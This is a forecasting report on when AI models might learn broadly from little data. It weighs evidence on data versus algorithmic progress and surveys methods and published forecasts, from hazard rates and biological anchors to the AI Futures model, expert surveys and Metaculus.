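New methods spread quickly once they work. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a central part of training at every leading AI company during 2025. Those companies still have the chips, staff and pretrained models to adopt another method as quickly. If a small team showed that a model could learn broadly from little data, the leading models might have the ability about a year later.

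But reinforcement learning spread quickly partly because language models had already been improving for a long time. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that they had become good enough to find some right answers by themselves, which this training requires. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

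Small prototypes can also mislead. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Others look good only at large scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, researchers describe their review of past advances, which found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A small team might therefore have the right idea but get unremarkable results.

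Sceptics make the simpler objection that how fast a prototype would spread is irrelevant until one exists. No published method learns language as broadly as a person does from a similar amount of text, and no known method seems able to get there with a larger budget alone. If so, somebody still has to find a missing idea, and nobody can plan when that will happen.

The best reply is that in-context learning may already be an early form of data-efficient generalisation. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of most ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people needed, and this report's working definition includes learning in the prompt. On this view, the remaining task is to make that learning broader and longer-lasting, which looks more like engineering. But the games were small and had fixed rules, so we can't tell from them how much more work it would take for models to learn a whole profession.

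The unpredictability of new ideas is also a reason to give a wide range of dates rather than a late one, because an idea that nobody can schedule could turn up next month. Discoveries are not completely random, either. Byrnes writes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that developers used the wrong balance of model size and data until the Chinchilla paper of 2022. He suspects they missed the mistake because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs. If he is right, growing compute makes some missing ideas easier to find.

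### Did progress come from data or algorithms?

A steady improvement in how well models learn from data would give forecasters something to extrapolate. Patel doubts that there has been much of one, and part of his case rests on how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on the data gap, he reasons roughly as follows:

1. The best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, by Epoch AI's count.
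2. A competitor can copy data by putting questions to a model and training on the answers, but can't copy training tricks in this way.
3. If tricks had produced most of the progress, competitors would need longer to catch up.

He concludes that data is the real driver.

The four-month gap could also have other explanations. Followers can learn many training tricks from published research, and these reduce the compute they need. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a follower needs about 45% less after four months. Followers may also tune their models to the benchmarks, in which case they are further behind in ordinary use than their scores indicate.

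A more serious problem is that a competitor can gain the benefits of the leader's algorithm by copying its model's answers. If a company discovered a better learning algorithm and used it to build a model that could solve a new class of mathematics problems, a competitor could train on that model's solutions and catch up without learning how the company did it. The four-month lag is therefore evidence of how followers catch up, but only weak evidence of how leaders get ahead.

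There are better reasons to agree with Patel. Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3, two open models with almost the same architecture. Qwen3 is far more capable, which he attributes to its larger training set and, above all, to the amount of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions in it. He says he is relying on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes settling the question by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute.

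Researchers have since done this on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Patel's website. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained small models on the combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. Changing from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved scores as much as using 12.0 times more compute, while changing the recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times more.

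The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding them up explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Their figures for compute fit this less well. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, but multiplying the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold. The gains may overlap more than the researchers suggest, or the measurements may be noisy.

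The experiment also used less than a three-millionth of the compute that went into the largest Llama 3.1 model. The researchers expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text, and some improvements to the training recipe help only at large scale. Much of the work in those years also went into making huge training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure. Algorithms may therefore account for a larger share at the scale of leading models. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the recent gains.

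Byrnes gives a different breakdown, which covers the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training it in 2019, and the open recipe nanochat now matches it for $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better text a factor of 8, better learning algorithms a factor of 5, and tuning the software to the hardware a factor of 2.5. He describes this as a quick check and says he has no experience training language models. His factor for better text is larger than his factor for better algorithms, which is consistent with the small experiment.

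Better training text gives only a limited kind of data efficiency. A model can learn more from each token of a filtered collection, but someone needs a much larger collection to filter, so this doesn't help a company that has only one manual for the model to learn from.

This made Millidge slightly more inclined to expect a long wait for general AI. He argues that if companies must pay experts to demonstrate one skill after another, their models still lack the core learning ability that a general AI would need. But companies may buy data simply because it is the cheapest way to improve a product this year. Millidge himself sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, including the success of reinforcement learning and bolder changes to architectures.

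### How fast are algorithms improving?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress look like strong evidence for an early breakthrough. They measure how much less compute developers need each year to train a model of a given ability. The best-known estimate, from a 2024 paper by the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho and others, is that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) found faster progress. So did *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published the same month by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI.

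| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models, without distilled ones | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, median | Models that caught up with earlier ones, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60-fold | |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
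| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |

Ho and colleagues first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. The researchers estimated k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, which gives a factor of about 6.

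Much of the uncertainty comes from k, which is based on three generations of Meta's Llama models. The first generation alone would give a factor of 5, the second a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20. Three model families from one company are limited evidence for an estimate about the whole industry.

MIRI used a simpler method. For each level of ability, it tracked the least compute any model had used to reach that level and measured how fast that record fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. These rates are higher partly because they include training after pretraining, and partly because they include distilled models, which are trained on the output of more capable ones and which Ho and colleagues left out.

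The method also depends on very few models. Epoch AI gives the extreme case of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month for a year would cut compute by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. MIRI itself expected a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with a range from 2 to 200.

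Even a reliable estimate might not measure how often new ideas arrive. Epoch AI discusses experiments that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from the transformer and the corrected balance of model size and data. Companies that only built larger models would have appeared to improve their algorithms every year, even though the ideas were old. The 20,000-fold figure is a bold extrapolation, because the experiments stopped five orders of magnitude short of 10²³.

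Byrnes accepts this explanation. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the corrected balance, better learning algorithms have made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year.

### Why saving compute is different from saving data

Training compute depends on model size multiplied by training tokens, so a sixfold saving in compute could mean a model a sixth of the size trained on the same text, a model of the same size trained on a sixth of the text, or a model and text that are both about 2.4 times smaller. The first case saves no data, and the estimates in the table don't distinguish between the three.

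Some improvements clearly save only compute. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, uses only part of its network on each token. Byrnes credits this design with a twofold or threefold gain in efficiency, but the model can still need just as much text.

Other methods save data by using more compute. The longest q0 run processed 96 billion tokens to learn what a standard model would learn from about 1.3 billion fresh ones. By the usual measure of algorithmic progress, that is much worse than standard training. A major advance in data efficiency could therefore fail to show up in these figures, or even make them worse.

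Ho and other researchers tried to separate savings in data from savings in parameters, and found that most software progress had come from needing less data. But Epoch AI calls this weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. Forethought, which expects rapid progress overall, also finds it unclear how much the data efficiency of training has improved.

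### What if AI systems do the research?

Forethought's argument avoids this problem, because it doesn't need data efficiency to improve steadily before the breakthrough. It runs as follows:

1. By training on enormous amounts of material about AI research, present methods produce models that are as useful to an AI company as its human researchers.
2. Those models then speed up AI research, including research on themselves, even if the company gets few new chips.
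3. They use this speed to find a learning algorithm that needs as little data as people do.
4. The algorithm works for ordinary jobs as well as for the digital tasks they developed it on.
5. Companies can collect the small amount of data that each job then requires within months.

AI systems that learn inefficiently could therefore still invent more data-efficient ways to learn. Forethought defines the starting point as the moment when a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. It guesses that the two together might make ten times as much progress as the researchers alone, because they have different strengths.

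Forethought lists several ways the algorithm might come about. Researchers could improve training from scratch, since the human brain shows that learning from little data is possible. They could extend in-context learning so that a model builds up new internal concepts as it works, instead of storing only words. Models could write their own practice material from a few real examples. If these all failed, huge numbers of AI researchers could search for a new approach.

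Forethought defends the fourth step against the objection that trained networks often fail on unfamiliar tasks. It argues that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. Human learning, for example, evolved for hunting and gathering, but people can use it for string theory. AI companies could also test for transfer directly by developing an algorithm on mathematics and code, then trying it on *World of Warcraft*, accounting software and awkward government computer systems.

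Collecting the data might then be quick. If 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Many companies would refuse to share these recordings with a supplier that also serves their competitors, but Forethought expects that most would accept a model that only they could use, at least in competitive industries.

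### Learning techniques that nobody has written about

Forethought also identifies two ways data could slow this process, one of which it calls the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. When AI systems invent a replacement, there will be at most a few papers about it, and models that learn inefficiently will not master it from those. They might then fall behind human researchers on new techniques, even if they match them on existing ones.

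AI systems could write the missing tutorials and worked examples themselves. That takes compute and time, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from text written by people. The company could also avoid techniques that take a lot of resources to teach, but then it might miss the best ones.

The other difficulty is that the quality of human work limits the training data it can provide. Much recent progress in training data has come from recording what experts know, or from having models rebuild software that people have written. Once models are better than the experts, there is nothing useful left to record. AI systems would then have to produce better demonstrations than any in their training data, for example by thinking about each problem for much longer. Forethought thinks they could, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

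It concludes that both difficulties would slow the process, but that it would still accelerate. For example, three successive advances that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months if each took 50% longer, so each would still be faster than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

This works only if the handicap stays about the same. If each advance moved the field further from anything people had written about and doubled the handicap, the three steps might take 12 months each. Forethought answers that better learning methods would reduce the handicap as research went on. That is plausible, but it assumes early success at what the research is meant to achieve.

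Forethought is less sure of the first step, in which AI systems match human researchers. There is plenty of code to train on but little data on research judgement, such as how to choose the next experiment. If training on some research tasks doesn't carry over to others, developers might have to record researchers at work or build practice tasks for every part of the job. Poor generalisation could then delay the automated research that is supposed to improve it.

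### Would enough computing power be available?

Research also needs compute, which may be a bigger obstacle than data. Suppose every doubling of total research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. If r is above 1, progress speeds up as AI systems improve themselves, and if r is below 1, it gradually dies away. Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

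Those estimates attribute all past software progress to research effort. If half of that progress came from training larger models, a true r of 0.8 would be estimated as 1.6. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly prevent the acceleration. However, some of the estimates assumed that software improved only threefold a year, and correcting that figure would raise r. After weighing both corrections, Epoch AI considers runaway progress less likely than it did before, but still possible.

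If better data drove much of past progress, this obstacle may be smaller. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comment appears in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, notes that automated researchers could test many improvements to training text through simple experiments that compare models trained on different selections of text. Better text would improve models without making them learn more like people, however, and a company might be content with that.

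A large acceleration should be visible in measures of capability. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, though their method also raised a false alarm 38% of the time when the rate had not changed. In real data up to late 2025, the rate nearly doubled in about April 2024. AI systems could do little research on their own then, so new training methods are a more likely cause than AI-driven research. Later accelerations will be harder to interpret, because companies are adding compute, data and AI assistance all at once.

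### The same missing ingredient, opposite lessons

Byrnes agrees with the sceptics that language models lack something fundamental, but he expects very rapid progress once somebody supplies it. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from the same gap between people and models that human-level AI is far away.

Bouchard lists data efficiency among several unsolved problems, along with generalisation, continual learning and learning from video. Since nobody understands how to solve them, Bouchard sees no reason to expect the solutions soon or all at once. More data can't make up for slow learning in fields that keep few records. Psychotherapists, for example, rarely record their sessions, and privacy makes it difficult to show real ones even to students. Fields also change, so a model that needs thousands of examples of a new situation will always be late.

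Bouchard wrote in late 2025, before models became good at ARC-AGI-3. Their later results on it weaken the claim that language models hardly adapt to anything new, but do less damage to the rest of the argument, because the models don't retain what they learned in a game once it is no longer in the prompt.

Byrnes is more concerned with what happens after the discovery. He takes the brain as proof that a general and data-efficient learning algorithm exists, and guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run one at human level. He also believes that researchers who have the right basic approach soon get close to the best efficiency it allows. The history of language models matters to him because, if learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since the transformer, most of the gain came with the original idea. A new kind of AI that needed little data and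 compute would be even quicker to refine, since researchers could run many experiments with few resources.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim about a single graphics card. Most methods so far that need less data do so by using more compute, and nobody has built a general system that needs far less of both. Byrnes also calls the history of language models fairly weak evidence for how a different kind of AI would develop.

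The two positions are compatible. The missing ingredient could take a long time to find, as Bouchard argues, and AI that far surpasses people could still follow soon after, as Byrnes argues. In that case, years of slow progress on data efficiency would not be evidence that the breakthrough was still far off.

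## How do forecasters put dates on an uncertain breakthrough?

Most published AI forecasts are about automated coding or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Hardly anyone has forecast when a model will learn a new subject broadly from a small dataset. A forecaster can estimate that date by extending a trend, estimating the chance of a breakthrough each year, breaking the problem into steps or asking experts. Depending on the assumptions, the estimate can range from a year or two to several decades.

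A forecast of when AGI will arrive is a poor guide to when data-efficient generalisation will, because either could come first. The LessWrong post on the human data gap argues that models could stay 100 times less data-efficient than people and still automate jobs quickly, since running another copy of a trained model can cost much less than a salary. One commenter on the post expects much larger models to become a "hobbled" kind of AGI that is slow to learn deep skills. Conversely, a model might learn new subjects quickly but make too many mistakes to replace anyone. A forecast for automated coding is an even poorer guide, because programmers have published so much material for models to learn from.

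### A question with a clear answer

A forecast needs a question that people on both sides would agree to settle in the same way. Here is one that follows the working definition in this report:

*By 31 December 2030, will a general-purpose AI model do at least as well as a typical graduate in four out of five new subjects, after both have studied the same 200,000 words on each?*

The organisers would invent the subjects after the model had finished training. These subjects might include a legal code, a programming language and a board game as deep as chess. The material could be up to 200,000 words long, about the length of a 400-page textbook. Twenty graduates would get a month to learn each subject, and their median score would set the standard. The exam problems would not appear in the material, but everyone could consult it while answering. The model could use any amount of compute and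 write its own practice exercises, but nobody could build special tools to help it.

Small changes to these terms could move the answer by years.

| Term | Change | Effect on the expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Data limit | 20 million words instead of 200,000 | Earlier, because ordinary fine-tuning would have more to work with |
| Newness | An obscure subject that already exists | Earlier, because pretraining may have covered it |
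| Kind of subject | Small games with fixed rules | Perhaps already met, judging by GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Breadth | One subject out of five | Much earlier |
| Memory | No access to the material during the exam | Later, because the model would have to retain what it learned |
| Human standard | The best of the twenty graduates | Later |

The number of subjects a model must pass has a large effect on its chance of success. If a model had a 50% chance of passing each of five subjects, independently of the others, it would have a 97% chance of passing at least one but only a 19% chance of passing at least four. A model that passes one subject is probably more likely to pass the next, so the real difference would be smaller.

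Forecasters often don't define the breakthrough they are predicting. In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction has no definition, so it is unclear how anyone will score it. Other people can sometimes make a vague forecast more precise. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* took Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", pieced together a definition from the company's statements and worked out what progress would have to look like along the way. It judged the prediction unlikely to come true.

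### Extending a trend

The simplest method divides the gap into yearly steps. If models need G times as much data as people and that ratio falls by a factor of g every year, the gap closes after

ln(G) / ln(g) years.

The table uses a gap of 1,000, which is possible if people's sensory experience counts as data, and a gap of 100,000, which is closer to the ratio for words alone. The yearly gains are illustrative because nobody has measured a yearly rate for data. They come from estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling.

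| Gap | 1.57-fold gain a year | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.3 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 100,000 | 25.5 years | 10.5 years | 6.4 years |

Even a large disagreement about the size of the gap shifts the forecast by only a few years. Making the gap 100 times larger adds 4.2 years at a threefold yearly gain and 2.6 years at a sixfold gain. The yearly rate of gain matters at least as much, and it is the number we know least about.

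A breakthrough may also depart from the trend. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the earlier scores. Progress in data efficiency could stall just as abruptly, because the known methods overlap and a few good years might use up most of the data savings they offer. The formula also assumes that progress in predicting text carries over to learning new subjects, which is in doubt.

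### A chance for each year

A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. It suits a breakthrough that depends on somebody having an idea, because it doesn't require steady progress beforehand. With a constant hazard rate of 10%, the chance of five years without success is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of success within five years is 41%.

The hazard rate is hard to choose. One approach is to count earlier changes of similar size. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate on LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski counts two big pivots in language models in about four years, or about one every two years. They are the chat training behind ChatGPT in 2022 and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. If one in five such changes were enough to bring data-efficient generalisation, the hazard rate would be about 10%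 a year. But the one-in-five figure is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

Another approach uses only the number of years without success. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance of success in the next m years, after n years of failure, as m/(n + m + 1). The forecaster has to choose when the search began, and the result depends on that choice. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, gives a 25% chance within five years. Counting from GPT-3 in 2020 gives 42%, and counting from the founding of AI as a field in 1956 gives 7%.

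The rate may not stay constant either. Investors are now paying for more people to look for new learning methods, which should raise the rate. But Patel argued in a June 2025 blog post that the yearly chance of AGI will fall if it hasn't arrived by about 2030, because companies can't keep increasing their training compute at the present pace after that.

### What five quiet years would mean

Someone who can't choose between a fast view and a slow one can give weight to both. Suppose the hazard rate seems equally likely to be 20% or 3% a year. The chance of five years without success is 33% on the fast view and 86% on the slow one. The average is 59%, so the chance of success within five years is again 41%.

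The mixed forecast matches the constant 10% at the start, but the two respond differently to failure. Five years without success are much less surprising on the slow view, so the fast view's share of the weight falls to

0.33 / (0.33 + 0.86), or 28%.

| Years without success | Constant 10%: chance in the next five years | Mixed forecast: weight on the fast view | Mixed forecast: chance in the next five years |
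|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 50% | 41% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 29% |
| 10 | 41% | 13% | 21% |

Someone who is sure of the 10% rate will always put the breakthrough about 6.6 years away, both today and in 2036 if it still hasn't happened. This is logically consistent, though people often mock such forecasts, but it means the forecaster learns nothing about the rate as time passes. Under the mixed forecast, the breakthrough starts out about seven years away, and after five years without one it is about thirteen years away. A forecaster whose predicted date moves back by more than a decade may therefore be updating correctly.

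A single year without a breakthrough should lower the weight on the fast view only from 50% to 45%, because even someone who holds that view expects most years to pass without success. Forecasters can learn faster if they also predict what should happen before the breakthrough. For example, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that by August 2025 models might be able to complete about half of programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The evaluation organisation METR calls the task length at which a model succeeds half the time its 50% time horizon. This horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically, but it did not make the very large jump that Greenblatt had thought possible. Greenblatt therefore became less confident that AGI would arrive within a few years.

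New evidence can also make a forecast less certain. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, told a reader that another year of data should, on average, narrow its forecasts. But if progress looked slower than expected, the group might become less confident, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

Forecasters can combine a trend with a hazard rate. If the gap is 100,000-fold and shrinks threefold a year, steady progress would close it in 10.5 years. If there is also a separate 10% chance each year of a breakthrough that closes the whole gap, the breakthrough has a 67% chance of coming first.

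### Biological anchors

Forecasters can also divide a hard question into parts that are easier to estimate. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy did this for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute training such a system would take, how fast better algorithms would lower that amount, how fast chips would get cheaper and how much someone would be willing to spend.

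Cotra based her estimates of training compute on facts about biology, which she called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the one most clearly connected to human-like learning. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and takes about 10⁹ seconds to reach adulthood, growing up takes about 10²⁴ operations. An AI system trained with roughly that much compute would have to learn about as efficiently as a child. She gave this anchor a weight of only 5%.

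She gave a total of 65% to three anchors that assume a network about as capable as the brain, with the data needs of ordinary machine learning. In these, the number of training examples grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, so a network ten times larger needs about 6.3 times as many examples. One example might last a second or several years, depending on how long the system must act before it finds out whether it did well. One reason to consider long examples was learning to learn, because a system can't tell how well it has learned a skill until it has finished.

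In 2022, Cotra moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she thought it might not be necessary to train models specifically to learn quickly.

Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 38 times the basic figure for a human lifetime, yet the model did not learn as efficiently as a person. So this much compute isn't enough with existing algorithms. The 5% weight was in effect Cotra's judgement of how likely somebody was to find better ones, and she could not have derived it from the calculations around it.

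### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025. The project's forecasting model starts with automated coding and then estimates how much AI systems would speed up AI research. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

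In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project describes a simple way to date this milestone. The method uses u, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, and assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months and that the Automated Coder would correspond to a u of 20. At that rate, u − 1 would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which gives a date of around May 2028.

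The forecast date is sensitive to the starting value. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible speed-up, based on a METR study whose results METR thought were too low. From that starting value, u − 1 must double almost nine times, and the date moves to spring 2030. The project also made estimates from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and its forecasters were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the parameters each time, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent forecasts.

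This model doesn't represent human-like learning separately, so the discovery of a data-efficient learning algorithm would appear in it only as a general speed-up. It also assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, guessed that modelling data separately would make the dates slightly later, at least where synthetic data can't fully replace real data.

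Another author, Brendan Halstead, thought the results were too confident. He lowered the model's chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, mainly to allow for things the model leaves out.

### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

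All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all mental work will arrive before 2028.

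This is a large change to base on one estimate. At the low end of METR's range, AI would account for only about a 1.2-fold speed-up. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusions. They also checked the result with several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a forecast that allows for that possibility should be somewhat later.

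### From automated research to data efficiency

Even a correct date for automated research leaves open when those systems would find a data-efficient method. A conditional forecast makes this step explicit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 60% chance of automated AI research by 2030. If it happens, there is a 70% chance that the AI researchers find such a method by 2032. If it doesn't, human researchers have a 20% chance of finding one by then. The overall chance is

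0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50%.

If the 70% were 30%, the total would fall to 26%. So two people can agree fully about automated coding and research and still give estimates for data efficiency that differ by a factor of two. The 70% reflects Forethought's argument that automated researchers would find a better learning algorithm, and nobody has data on this because automated research of this kind has never happened.

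Splitting a forecast into ever more steps can also make the estimate too low. Multiplying the chances of five steps at 80% each gives only 33%. But success at one step often makes the next more likely, and there may be a route that skips a step.

### What individuals have said

A few well-known people have given dates for something close to human-like learning. In his June 2025 post, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job in any white-collar role as easily and quickly as a person. In December 2025, he wrote that this kind of learning might take another 5 to 10 years to work out. Ilya Sutskever told him in November 2025 that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away.

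The month before, Andrej Karpathy had told Patel that AGI was about a decade away, and had listed continual learning among the missing abilities. He defined AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. This definition is broader than Patel's or Sutskever's, since a system might learn like a person and still lack the reliability or physical skill for some jobs.

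Some people at Anthropic expected a solution much sooner. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Without an agreed test of what is satisfying, people could still disagree after 2026 about whether that prediction came true.

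### Surveys, panels and forecasting sites

The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. Since 2016, it has questioned researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put nearly the same questions as earlier rounds to 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the next round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

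The researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. But when asked when machines could take over every occupation, they answered 2098, 56 years after the 2042 estimate for tasks. The gap is hard to explain because occupations are made up of tasks, and Portfolio notes that AI Impacts could not fully account for it.

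The forecast also depends on how researchers combine answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that respondents give only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves. Suppose one person thinks the hazard rate is 20% and another thinks it is 3%. Their median dates are about 3 and 23 years away, which average to 13. If the analyst instead averages their probabilities for each year, the combined forecast reaches 50% after about 7 years.

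Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 was about 40%. The definition of AGI is demanding. As Lee summarises it, AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

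Anyone can make predictions on the website Metaculus, where the combined forecasts in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The weaker milestone requires a single system to pass several tests, including exploring all 24 rooms of the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. This test limits how much data the system can use, but only for one old video game. The 2032 question has harder tests, including assembling a model car from its instructions, and so requires robotics.

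| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, late 2025 | Continual learning, solved satisfactorily | 2026 |
| Patel, June 2025 | Learning on the job like a person | Even odds by 2032 |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | Learning as well as a person | 2030–2045 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Any economically valuable task | About 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
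| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The three forecasts of when AI will learn like a person, or learn satisfactorily on the job, range from 2026 to 2045. They are the opinions of three individuals, two of whom lead or work for AI companies, so they don't represent expert views as a whole.

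### How have earlier forecasts fared?

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from the previous 18 months, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. What they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

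| Forecast | Predicted value or date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on the mathematics test FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
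| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, not yet formally validated |

Todd explains that one cause was that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he put many of his estimates halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so low scores can climb much faster than expected.

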